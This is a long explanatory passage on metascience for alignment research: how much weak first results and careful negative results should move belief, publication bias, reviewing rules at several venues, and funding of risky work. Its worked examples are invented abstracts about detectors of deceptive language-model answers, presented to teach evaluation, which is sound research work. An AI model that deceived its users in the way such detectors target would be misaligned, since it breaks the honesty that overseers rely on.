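
The small size of the field before 2022 also limits what anyone can learn now. Even counting preprints and forum posts, there may not be 400 first combination papers from those years. The field was far larger by 2024, and the five years for that year's papers will end in 2029. Researchers could sample those papers now and record each one's setting while most outcomes are still unknown.

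## What is a negative result worth beside a weak first result?

A careful negative result showing that a popular method doesn't work as expected is usually worth more than a weak first result, because it should change more minds and free more people for other work. A negative result is worth very little if hardly anyone believed in the method. Researchers publish far fewer negative results than they obtain, so readers can seldom compare the two.

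### Failed attempts and informative failures

Most machine learning experiments try to rule out the assumption that a proposed method does not perform significantly better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems. In the position paper *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) call a result negative if the experiment can't rule this out. They distinguish new methods that fail to beat the best existing ones from established methods that do worse than people expected. Their example of the second kind is recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. In 1994, Bengio and colleagues described how the training signal fades in these networks, and three years later other researchers designed a new kind of network specifically to fix this.

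By this definition, many weak first results are negative results described optimistically. The invented active-learning detector led by six answers out of 200, which could easily be luck, so the experiment didn't rule out that active learning adds nothing. The same numbers could have been presented as a failure.

Readers wouldn't have learned much from that version either. Suppose both detectors had caught 122 of the 200 deceptive answers. If their mistakes were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −10 to +10 percentage points, so active learning might be very useful or quite harmful. With 5,000 answers, the interval would shrink to about two points either way, and a tie would be informative because it would rule out any large gain.

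Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, proposes three categories of negative result. A methodological failure comes from a flawed experiment, such as one with too small a sample. A substantive null result comes from a sound experiment that found no effect. The third category covers cases where nobody can tell which of these happened. Lee thinks that sound null results are almost always informative, but that flawed experiments are worth describing only if the mistake is common enough that describing it would help others avoid it.

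A failure is also more useful if the researchers can explain it. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026, wants more negative results, including attempts to formalise an idea "that failed for an articulable reason". The critique of contrast-consistent search gave such a reason.

### How far each result should move belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare the two sorts of paper:

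odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the method works / chance of the result if it doesn't)

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose people give a new combination a 10% chance of working, and then a small study reports a gain. A study like this has a 50% chance of finding a gain if the method works and, because of luck and weak baselines, a 25% chance if it doesn't. The reported gain therefore doubles the odds that the method works, from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability to about 18%.

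Suppose another group runs a large test with well-tuned baselines and finds no gain. The chance of this result is 0.1 if the method works and 0.95 if it doesn't, so the odds that the method works fall to about a tenth of what they were.

| Result | Chance if the method works | Chance if it doesn't | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak positive, new combination | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10% | 18% |
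| Weak negative, new combination | 0.5 | 0.75 | 10% | 7% |
| Careful negative, popular method | 0.1 | 0.95 | 50% | 9.5% |
| Careful negative, method few believed in | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.55% |

The two careful negative results are equally strong evidence, but only the one on the popular method changes what researchers do. It gives a team that was undecided about that method a good reason to look elsewhere. The other result lowers a method's chance of success from 5% to 0.55%, and nobody was going to spend a year on that method even at 5%.

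One objection is that the careful test covers only one version of the method, and the researchers may have chosen the wrong settings or made a mistake in the code. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same problem, since a small gain may also depend on particular settings or a convenient dataset. That is true, but one solid success is enough to show that some version works, and other versions could still succeed after one solid failure.

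Suppose, in the same example, that if any version of the popular method works, there is only a 50% chance that the researchers tested a working one. The chance of a negative result is then 0.525 if some version works (half of 0.1 plus half of 0.95), compared with 0.95 if none does. Belief that some version works falls from 50% to 36%, rather than to 9.5% as before. Papers reporting negative results should therefore list the versions tested, and readers shouldn't treat the failure of one version as a failure of the whole idea.

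### How many people would change course

The value of a result also depends on how many teams act on it. Suppose each team's next-best project has a 15% chance of success and all successes are equally valuable. A team that switches to the new combination after the weak positive result raises its chance of success by about three percentage points. If four teams do so, the expected gain is 0.13 successes. A team that leaves the popular method after the careful negative result gains about 5.5 points. If 12 of the 20 teams using it leave, the expected gain is 0.66 successes, about five times as much. The gain per team is less than twice as large, so most of the difference comes from the number of teams.

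This sum leaves out crowding. In Kitcher's model, the last few teams on a popular method add almost nothing, so the sum understates the value of moving them elsewhere. But a few teams should probably stay, because the method still has a 9.5% chance.

It also assumes that people respond to evidence. Google DeepMind's team did when it made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but the null results on debate mainly led researchers to change how they tested it. And many alignment methods don't have 20 teams to redirect. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the equivalent of 15 full-time people work on that agenda, testing a range of overlooked ideas. A null result about one of those ideas might free two or three of those people.

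In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, the economists Frankel and Kasy (2022) reach a similar rule for journals with limited space. If published findings guide decisions, journals should publish the ones that change beliefs enough. Frankel and Kasy add that precise null results can deserve publication for the sake of future studies. For example, a precise null could keep readers from being too impressed by a lucky result the following year.

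They also point out that journals choosing papers by their findings has a serious drawback. Readers see an unrepresentative set of results, so standard statistical methods no longer give valid answers. A rule based on results also undervalues some good experiments. The careful test of the 5% method had a 0.9 chance of finding a gain if the method works and a 0.05 chance if it doesn't. Finding a gain would have raised belief that the method works to 49%. There was about a 9% chance of that, so the experiment may well have been worth running, even though the negative result changed nobody's plans.

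### Where the negative results go

Psychologists can use registered reports to estimate how many negative results go missing. In a registered report, reviewers judge a study's plan before anyone collects data. If they accept the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow it. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, more than 300 journals now offer it.

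*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, since researchers choose the format and may use registered reports more often for ideas they doubt.

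There was a similar gap in research on extrasensory perception and psychokinesis, the supposed ability to move things with the mind. *Registered reports: an early example and analysis* found that 8.4% of 131 statistical tests in registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in other papers. If these powers don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The figure for registered reports is consistent with that, because its 95% interval runs from 4.0% to 16.8%.

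Preregistration, or announcing a plan in advance, may not be enough without a promise to publish. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't, and did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered ones. With ordinary preregistration, researchers can still leave a disappointing study unpublished, and journals can still reject it.

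At least one area of machine learning has similar problems. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared it with a standard numerical method. Of these papers, 76 (93%) claimed that machine learning did better, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. Only four papers reported that it did worse. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven.

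McGreivy and Hakim also found a way to detect missing results. Physics-informed neural networks are a popular method for such equations, but specialists know they are slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. In a random sample of 60 papers that used them, only 8% of the abstracts mentioned how much time or computation they took compared with standard methods, and only 12% of the papers mentioned it anywhere. Among the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 80% of the abstracts included this comparison. Authors evidently tend to report efficiency when it makes their method look good. McGreivy and Hakim consider this evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

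Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for alignment. In the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon*, an organiser of the Alignment Journal expects its mostly theoretical topics to suffer less from publication bias than psychology or economics. That is plausible for proofs but much less so for experiments with probes or new training methods, where a researcher can easily drop a disappointing run.

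Leaving negative results unpublished can lead a field to accept false claims even when every published result is honest. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models groups that test a claim one after another. In the model, journals publish every positive result but only some negative ones, and readers update their beliefs as if they were seeing every result. If the tests wrongly support 5% of false claims and miss 40% of true ones, a false claim will probably become accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't always help, because when too few negative results are published, each new publication tends to strengthen belief in the false claim.

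Nissen and colleagues describe an analysis of antidepressant trials in which the publication of negative results fell short of that 20%. Journals published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative. They published another five negative trials as positive.

Weak studies need far more negatives to break even, and the same model puts the break-even point at 57% for the weak study from the earlier example. Suppose eight groups run that study on a method that doesn't work. On average, two will find a gain and six won't. A reader who starts with a 10% belief that the method works should lower it to about 4% after seeing all eight results, but will raise it to 31% after seeing only the two gains and taking them at face value.

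### AI systems that learn from a biased record

AI systems now search the literature, suggest hypotheses, run experiments and review the results. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that these systems inherit publication bias and can make it worse. Chauhan measures the bias in a body of literature as a gap:

gap = share of claims presented as successful − share of claims that hold up

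Chauhan assumes that psychology papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful, and compares this with the 36% success rate from a project that repeated 100 studies. The gap of 56 percentage points is only rough, since a replication can fail even when the original claim is true.

The gap could then widen in three steps. A search for a hypothesis tends to return papers that support it, because papers with null results often use different words. A language model then summarizes these papers as a neater story than the evidence justifies, and an automated reviewer may favor confident and novel claims. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined 2.18. The multipliers are judgements based on related studies, not measurements of a working system. Multiplying psychology's gap of 0.56 by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. Chauhan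 therefore treats the result as an index, though the claim that the gap widens is safer to rely on than the number.

Chauhan's best example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Many papers supported the idea before 2016, when a large study across several laboratories found little evidence for it. An AI system that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose a programme of research on ego depletion without inventing any facts.

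Lee also thinks that language models overestimate how often experiments succeed, but hasn't tested this. Lee proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and comparing their predictions with what happened. There is already some evidence that failures are useful training data. Lee cites Toniato and colleagues, who found that a language model predicted chemical reactions more accurately when its training included failed ones.

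Lee also argues for publishing more failures now that language models can search thousands of reports quickly. Leaving failures unpublished was reasonable when finding somebody else's failed attempt took longer than repeating it. Old failures are now much easier to find, provided that somebody has written them down.

This matters for alignment because AI agents have begun to do some of the research. Anthropic had agents develop methods for fixing ten known alignment failures, and their best methods outperformed those that 28 experienced researchers had developed in up to eight hours. Agents like these could log every failed experiment with very little effort. But if nobody keeps the logs, they could produce more unrecorded failures than human researchers did.

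### Proposals for publishing more null results

A registered report gives researchers a promise of publication before they have results, which removes the temptation to present a null result as a small success. McGreivy and Hakim want machine learning journals and conferences to accept registered reports. Karl and colleagues suggest a faster version, in which researchers submit a finished paper with the results removed. Reviewers make a first decision based on the idea and the experimental design, then see the results when they check the full paper.

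Either format would suit first combination papers, since the new pairing of method and setting is already in the plan. A dated, accepted plan could also protect a claim to be first, giving the authors time to build a strong baseline.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity, which might ease concerns that the format favours dull research.

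Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, recommend preregistration, larger samples and more reporting of negative results across AI research, though they acknowledge that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful. Most AI experiments don't need human volunteers, so larger samples are often easier to obtain than in psychology. NeurIPS held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but the practice hasn't caught on. Karl and colleagues attribute this partly to the speed of the field and to researchers' need to change their plans as they go.

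The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a registry of planned experiments, linked to a venue that would publish the results whether positive or negative. The post lists so many difficulties that it concludes "this doesn't seem like a very good idea". For example, a registry might make dangerous research easier to find. It might also lead people to copy one another's projects, although it could equally keep them from all starting with the same bad idea.

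The Alignment Journal welcomes negative results but isn't quite the venue the post described. It expects papers to make a claim that matters beyond any particular model or dataset, and it has no plans yet to publish replications of experiments. Its editors would probably welcome a proof that a method can't work. A careful experiment showing that a popular training technique adds nothing might be harder to publish there, unless the paper connected the result to a theory.

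### Cost, quality and premature burial

Writing up a failure takes time that a researcher could spend on the next project. Covering several projects in one short post takes less time. The blogger boristhebrave did this in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, after spending part of a sabbatical on independent research, and included only the failures that still had "something to say".

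Posts like this can help readers but may not do much for a career. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* models laboratories that compete for funding. Under two of its three funding rules, publishing negative results reduces false findings only if those results carry almost as much prestige as positive ones. This need not conflict with the 20% threshold from Nissen and colleagues, who ask what readers will believe if the quality of research stays the same. In the competition model, careless laboratories can gain an advantage because they find more positive results. A low-status venue for null results could therefore correct readers' beliefs without giving anyone a reason to work more carefully.

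Quality is a harder problem because, as the registry post points out, a failed project is hardly evidence against a technique if readers don't trust the people who tried it. Lee warns that a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than the present lack of reports. In the earlier example, a weak negative result should lower belief only from 10% to 7%, so it does little harm unless readers mistake it for a careful one. Open code would help, since other people could check whether a surprising failure was caused by a bug.

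Early failures can also end work on good ideas. Nissen and colleagues found that true claims usually survive in their model, unless people start with so little belief that one or two unlucky results end the research. Many new combinations are in this position. Suppose a method works, but people give it only a 10% chance and will drop it if their belief falls below 5%. Two negative results in a row from weak studies would lower their belief to 4.7%. Since a weak study misses a working method half the time, at least a quarter of working methods would be lost. A single careful test would wrongly end work on only one in ten, so it is worth spending more on the first few tests of a new idea.

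## How should reviewers judge a weak first paper?

Reviewers usually see a new combination before anyone has run a second test of it, so they judge it on very little evidence. The venues that publish alignment research give reviewers quite different instructions. None of the four discussed here requires a record score, and two don't strictly require novelty.

### What the written rules ask for

Under NeurIPS's 2026 reviewing guidelines, reviewers can count a novel combination of existing techniques as original, and they should consider whether the paper explains the reasoning behind it well. So besides being first, a paper has to explain why it combines those techniques.

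In 2026, NeurIPS authors also had to choose one of five contribution types, and nobody could change the choice after submission. Most papers belong in the General type, but three of the others matter here:

- "Concept and Feasibility" is for highly novel ideas that are too large to validate in one paper. NeurIPS (2026) gives the example of capsule networks, a new design of neural network that its inventors tested on small tasks based on handwritten digits. A toy task is evidently acceptable, but the bar for originality is high, and an ordinary pairing of known parts probably wouldn't clear it.
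- "Use-Inspired" papers may apply existing methods in a new context if they analyse why particular choices work or fail. The problem has to come from people outside the NeurIPS community, which rules out quiz questions that the authors made up.
- "Negative Results" also have to clear a high bar. A disappointing experiment isn't enough without a deeper analysis of the failure, and the result should contradict something that many people believe.

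The fixed choice can hurt a weak first paper. Suppose a team submits a small gain as a General paper and a reviewer shows that the gain is noise. The paper may still offer a useful negative result, but the reviewers can't judge it as one.

NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published acceptance rates for each type, so outsiders can't tell how hard the two high bars are to meet in practice. The main track as a whole accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers (24.5%) the year before, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

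Under ICLR's 2026 guide, reviewers consider whether a paper adds new knowledge, and failing to match the best existing score isn't in itself a reason to reject it. But the guide is strict about experiments, and its sample of a good negative review criticises a paper for too few runs, results that mostly aren't statistically significant, and a competing method that the authors may not have tuned.

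The same guide is lenient about claims to be first. Authors don't have to compare their work with papers that exist only as preprints, or with any paper published in the two months before the deadline. Alignment researchers post much of their work as preprints and forum posts, so a false claim to be first could pass review at ICLR without anyone breaking a rule.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) doesn't require a novel method. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. A reviewer who is unsure whether anyone would be interested should normally assume that some readers would. If the claims go beyond the evidence, the authors can run more experiments or claim less. Claiming less is better for a weak first paper, because it requires no new experiments and leaves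 an accurate record of what the authors tried.

The Alignment Journal doesn't insist on strict novelty either, but its other demands would be the hardest for a weak first paper to meet. A paper needs more than a "token connection" to alignment, and it should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. The editors expect to decline some papers without review, including those on unprincipled training techniques that rely mainly on performance scores. They also want serious caveats stated prominently, for example in the abstract.

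People who repeat a first paper's experiments now have a better chance of publishing their results. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event for studies that re-examine published work, became an official NeurIPS track this year. It accepted 16 papers, all of which TMLR had already accepted. Four are about interpretability, and two of those are separate reproductions of the same paper. The best-paper award went to a study that used AI agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers. The track is tiny compared with the main track, which has thousands of papers, but the priority rule gives second teams so little credit that even a small track could matter to them.

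### How reviewers treat novelty in practice

Scientists often complain that reviewers dislike new ideas. In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) checked this using 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* from 2013 to 2018, and 6,785 submitted to 47 Institute of Physics journals in 2018. Like Uzzi and colleagues, they measured novelty by the unusual pairs of journals in a manuscript's references, and conventionality by the typical pairs.

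The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 6.5 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The gap between the most and least conventional fifths was larger, at 16.3 points in favour of conventional manuscripts. Editors also preferred novel work when reviewers' recommendations were similar. An author therefore did best with a new idea in a familiar setting, which describes many first combination papers. The study can't show whether the novel papers' claims were true, and its biology and physics journals may differ from machine learning conferences.

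AI reviewers may focus on different things than human reviewers do. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 was about 11 times less likely than human reviewers to comment on a paper's novelty and about seven times more likely to comment on its implications. Today's models are much better and may not do the same, but a reviewer who relies on one should specifically ask it to look for earlier work.

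### A rubric for alignment papers

Navaie proposes that venues score alignment papers on eight principles: transparency, full reporting, claims in proportion to evidence, independent verification, care of data and code, adversarial testing, accounting for uncertainty, and relevance to decisions. A paper gets 0 on a principle if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly there, and 2 if the paper meets a stated threshold. Scorers use only the paper and the materials it links to, and choose the lower score when in doubt.

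To score 2 for independent verification, a paper needs a replication by another team, a structured attack by outsiders, or a package designed for such checks that people have used. Hardly any new paper could manage this, so Navaie asks for less when a claim has lower stakes. An exploratory paper only has to label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A paper meant to steer research agendas should also have an analysis plan, report null results and provide what others need to replicate it. A paper claiming that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures needs an independent replication or adversarial test.

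Authors can thus lower the standard their paper must meet by claiming less. The active-learning detector could count as exploratory work if its authors said only that they had tried it on quiz questions. Calling it "a promising route to honest AI" justifies a much higher standard.

Navaie's pilot study applied five simpler yes-or-no markers to ten papers, none of which cited an independent check. Nine papers discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but only one met the marker for transparency and only one met the marker for complete reporting, so most did much less to help others find further limitations. The four that reported worst-case or adversarial tests were the four papers on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and robustness, where such tests are the subject. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

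Navaie also tried the full rubric on eight influential papers, including the 2017 paper on human preferences, the 2020 paper on summaries and the InstructGPT paper. All eight scored zero on full reporting and on accounting for uncertainty. Navaie says independent verification scored near zero too, but its published scores average about 0.6 out of 2. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed on 20 of 24 scores. That suggests people can apply the rubric consistently, but nobody has tested whether papers with higher scores turn out to be more reliable.

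### More papers for the same reviewers

A first combination paper may be one of the easiest kinds of paper to produce with AI, because the method already has public code and the setting often has public test questions. An AI agent can list pairings that nobody seems to have tried, run a small experiment on each, and write up any that show a gain. If it tries 20 useless pairings and each has a 10% chance of showing a gain by chance, it will have about two "firsts" to report.

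Monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest preprint server for AI research, took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569. They then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, says that AI tools are helping to drive the increase. The totals can't show how many of these papers are thin, because the same tools also help people finish good work sooner.

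On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that submissions still rose, to about 42,000 in October. A cap on individuals can't do much about thousands of people who each post one thin paper.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes how much researchers can share depend on volunteer moderators' time rather than on how much science the researchers do. The cap could also affect what they share. A researcher with two slots a month has a reason to combine several small results into one better paper, but also to leave out the null results, since they earn the least credit.

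arXiv has other rules for careless writing. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). But a paper with accurate references can still be thin, so someone has to read it to judge its substance.

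The Alignment Journal plans to pay for that reading, at roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. In a trial at a 2025 conference, payments came to about $850 per paper. One reviewer of each accepted paper will also write a public abstract describing its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. This abstract would be particularly useful for a weak first paper, because readers would see a warning such as "the lead of six answers could easily be luck" beside the paper's own summary.

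AI makes checking easier as well. Ellington and colleagues had a language model build simple baselines, which recovered most of the published gains. Reviewers can now reasonably ask for a comparison that would once have taken a student several weeks.

### A procedure in five steps

A reviewer could treat any first combination paper as follows:

1. Check the priority claim against preprints and forum posts as well as conference papers.
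2. Ask why the combination should work, and what else would be true if that reason is right.
3. Ask for the strongest baseline that the authors can run cheaply.
4. Compare each claim with the evidence for it.
5. Ask what result would persuade the authors to give up the idea.

A paper has to report the baseline in the third step, whether or not its own method does better. A reviewer who requires papers to beat the baseline will reject honest papers and teach authors to choose easier comparisons.

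### The steps applied to the active-learning paper

According to the invented abstract, nobody has used active learning to detect deceptive answers. A reviewer should search for the idea under other names too, since an earlier team may have written about "lies" or "truthfulness" and called its method "choosing informative examples". If the reviewer finds an earlier experiment, the authors should cite it and drop the claim to be first, but the paper may still be worth publishing as a second test. Otherwise, the authors can keep the claim and say where they looked.

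The abstract gives no reason why the combination should work. A plausible one is that most examples improve a detector very little, so people should label the ones that are hard for it to classify. If that's right, active learning should help most when there are few labels, and its lead should shrink as people label more of the available examples. Reporting results after 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels would test this. A lead that appears only at 200 labels is probably luck.

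The results also have a serious gap. The abstract gives the number of deceptive answers each detector catches, but not the number of honest answers it flags by mistake. A detector that flagged every answer would catch all 200 deceptive ones. The reviewer should ask for a comparison in which both detectors flag the same share of honest answers, say 5%. Two simple baselines would be to flag the longest answers and to ask the model whether its answer was true.

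The reviewer can learn more about the lead of six answers without a new experiment. Both detectors saw the same 200 deceptive answers, so the authors can count the answers that only one of them caught:

| Caught only by active learning | Caught only by random labelling | Totals | Chance of so uneven a split if the two are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 128 and 122 | 33% |
| 6 | 0 | 128 and 122 | 3% |

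These percentages come from treating each answer in the first two columns as a coin toss. The totals are the same in both rows, but the second row is much better evidence that these two detectors differ. Even then, another training run might reverse the order, so the authors should train each detector several times.

Whatever those numbers turn out to be, results on quiz questions can't support the phrase "a promising route to honest AI" in the last sentence of the abstract. A reviewer could suggest "worth testing on harder questions" instead.

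They should also say what result would make them drop the idea. They might choose a lead for active learning of less than one point, averaged over five training runs, on a test with about 2,100 new deceptive answers. On a test of that size, a three-point lead would be twice its standard error, assuming that the detectors' mistakes are independent. They needn't run the test before publishing. Writing down the threshold gives the next team a target and makes it harder for anyone to explain away a failure later.

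No venue should accept the original version. TMLR could publish the revised version even if its performance lead disappeared, as long as readers learned something from it. NeurIPS would probably want more, and the Alignment Journal might decline both versions without review because the evidence is almost entirely performance scores.

### The steps applied to a negative paper

Now consider another invented abstract:

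> Many researchers detect deceptive answers by asking a model the same question in several ways and flagging answers that change. We tested three versions of this method on 5,000 deceptive answers, with each set to flag 5% of honest answers. The best version caught 61.0% of the deceptive answers, and flagging the longest answers caught 60.6%. Repeated questioning therefore cannot detect deception.

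The paper doesn't claim to be first, but it does claim that repeated questioning is a popular method, and the reviewer should check that as carefully as a claim to be first. If only two small papers have ever used the method, a negative result about it will change few people's plans.

Reviewers should next ask why the method failed to beat such a crude rule. Perhaps longer answers contain more details that can change, so repeated questioning is mostly a slow way to measure length. Comparing deceptive and honest answers of equal length would test this. If the method then catches only about 5% of the deceptive answers while flagging 5% of the honest ones, it does no better than chance, and length explains its earlier success. NeurIPS wants this kind of deeper analysis from a negative result.

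When a paper reports that a popular method does badly, the reviewer should worry about a weak version of that method as well as a weak baseline. The authors should first show that they can reproduce the method's published results with the original code. They should also have tuned it about as carefully as its supporters would.

The claims here also need to be narrower. If the two detectors' mistakes are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about −1.5 to +2.3 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large advantage over flagging long answers. But the method caught 61% of deceptive answers, so it can detect some deception. It would be accurate, and still quite damaging, to say that these three versions add little to answer length on these questions.

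For a negative paper, the last step is to ask what result would reopen the question. The paper could name one, such as some version of the method beating the length rule by five points on a new set of answers. People who still believe in the method would then know what to aim for.

After these changes, the negative paper would be the better of the two. TMLR could accept it based on its evidence, and it would have a reasonable chance as a Negative Results paper at NeurIPS if the explanation about length held up.

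### Would strict review have stopped good early work?

RLHF is the most obvious reason to worry about rejecting weak first papers. In 2019, people preferred the first three sentences of a text to summaries written by Ziegler and colleagues' models. A reviewer who required the models to beat that baseline would have rejected part of the work that led to InstructGPT.

The five steps wouldn't have led to that rejection. Ziegler and colleagues reported the embarrassing baseline themselves and were frank about what had gone wrong, which makes their paper close to a model of how to publish a weak result. A reviewer might have asked for more runs but would have found little overclaiming to correct.

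The other early papers would mostly have needed small changes. The debate paper already made cautious claims about its theory, and a reviewer could have just asked for the missing comparison with a single helper who might be lying. The second step might have exposed the central mistake in contrast-consistent search before publication, because anyone who asked what else would satisfy the consistency rule could have thought of a counterexample without running an experiment.

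Sparse autoencoders are a harder case. In 2023, the third step would have required comparing them with an ordinary probe, and they would probably have performed worse. Some reviewers would then have rejected the papers regardless of the instructions, but it would have been better to publish them with the unfavourable comparison.

Rules about subject matter might have been a bigger obstacle for these papers than rules about evidence. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving are advisers to the Alignment Journal, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell is one of its senior editors. The theory behind debate and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning would fit the journal's scope well. The 2019 work on summaries might not, since it presented a training technique supported mainly by empirical evidence.

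Defenders of strict review can also point out that rejected papers seldom disappear. The debate paper and the 2019 paper on language models both circulated as preprints, so other researchers could build on them without waiting for a conference. That defence is slightly weaker now. According to The Decoder, arXiv expects proof that a venue has already accepted a review article or position paper. A proposal with very little experimental support might count as a position paper.

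The damage from a rejection also depends on who receives it. OpenAI could pay a team to continue after poor summaries, but a student with the same results might have changed topics. Nobody can count the good ideas abandoned after a harsh review, so reviewers can't entirely dismiss the objection. They can reduce the risk by saying whether they are rejecting the idea or only the claims, because a student can fix the claims in an afternoon.

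## How should funders treat weak first results?

Reviewers judge finished work, but funders pay for work that hasn't happened yet. A reviewer may be right to reject the invented active-learning paper, because six quiz answers don't support its claims, and a funder may still be right to give its authors $20,000 for a better test. If a careful paper has already answered its question, it may deserve publication but no further money.

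Funders also back many projects at once, so most can fail as long as a few do well. This works only if the projects don't all fail for the same reason. If a funder backs ten methods that each independently have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, so that they work or fail together, the chance is 10%.

Finally, a funder can give a little money now and more later if the early results hold up, whereas a journal has to accept or reject a paper.

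### Do funders avoid new ideas?

Most grant agencies make little use of these advantages. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which reviewers score proposals one by one and the agency funds them from the highest score down until the money runs out. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) points out that a small chance of a breakthrough and a near-certain minor advance can get the same low score for impact, so a funder can't tell them apart by that score.

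In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied how evaluators treat new ideas in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 150 early-stage proposals to 142 researchers, each of whom scored about 15, producing 2,130 scores. Evaluators and applicants didn't know one another's names. Boudreau's team measured a proposal's novelty by looking for pairs of medical keywords that had never appeared together in earlier papers.

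Scores fell by an estimated 2.7 points on a ten-point scale from the least to the most novel proposals. The most novel fifth accounted for most of the drop, and at low levels of novelty, a little more novelty raised scores. A first combination proposal might therefore avoid the penalty, since it usually combines one familiar method with one familiar problem.

The evidence for the penalty is weaker than the design suggests. The study randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, but it didn't randomize how novel the proposals were, and the estimate uses only 689 of the scores. The estimate also depends on adjustments for topic, the applicant's record and other features of the proposal. Without them, the drop was 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues also can't rule out that the most novel ideas really were worse on average.

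Evaluators were also harsher on proposals close to their own work, and the evidence for this is firmer because the assignment was random. The closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones. Ranking proposals by the closest experts' scores alone would have moved them by about 32 places on average. An alignment funder that sends a debate proposal to a debate specialist and a side-effects proposal to an outsider could easily mistake a difference in the reviewers' harshness for a difference in the proposals' quality.

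Panel meetings may further disadvantage novel proposals. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study in which Feliciani and colleagues examined ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Individual reviewers scored novel and conventional proposals about equally, but after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than others with the same scores. The average funding rate was 21.4%. One proposed remedy is a "golden ticket", which lets each panel member fund one proposal per round without anyone else's agreement. Simulations suggest it would help novel proposals, but there is little evidence yet from real competitions.

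### Patience with failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied the effects of tolerating early failure by comparing scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute supports people for seven years, while most funders offer three to five, and doesn't demand early results. Its scientists used more novel keywords and produced both more hits and more flops, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks. But the institute also selects its scientists differently, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from its tolerance of early failure.

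A European study is less encouraging. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) found no clear sign that long, generous grants from the European Research Council led established scientists to take more risks. Early-career winners did take more risks than applicants rejected in the second stage, but partly because the rejected applicants had become more cautious.

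Reviews partway through a project can also punish risk-taking. Franzoni and Veugelers cite research by Azoulay and Greenblatt on renewals of the most common type of NIH grant. When the first stage of a project showed more risk-taking, the renewal rate was 4% to 9.5% lower.

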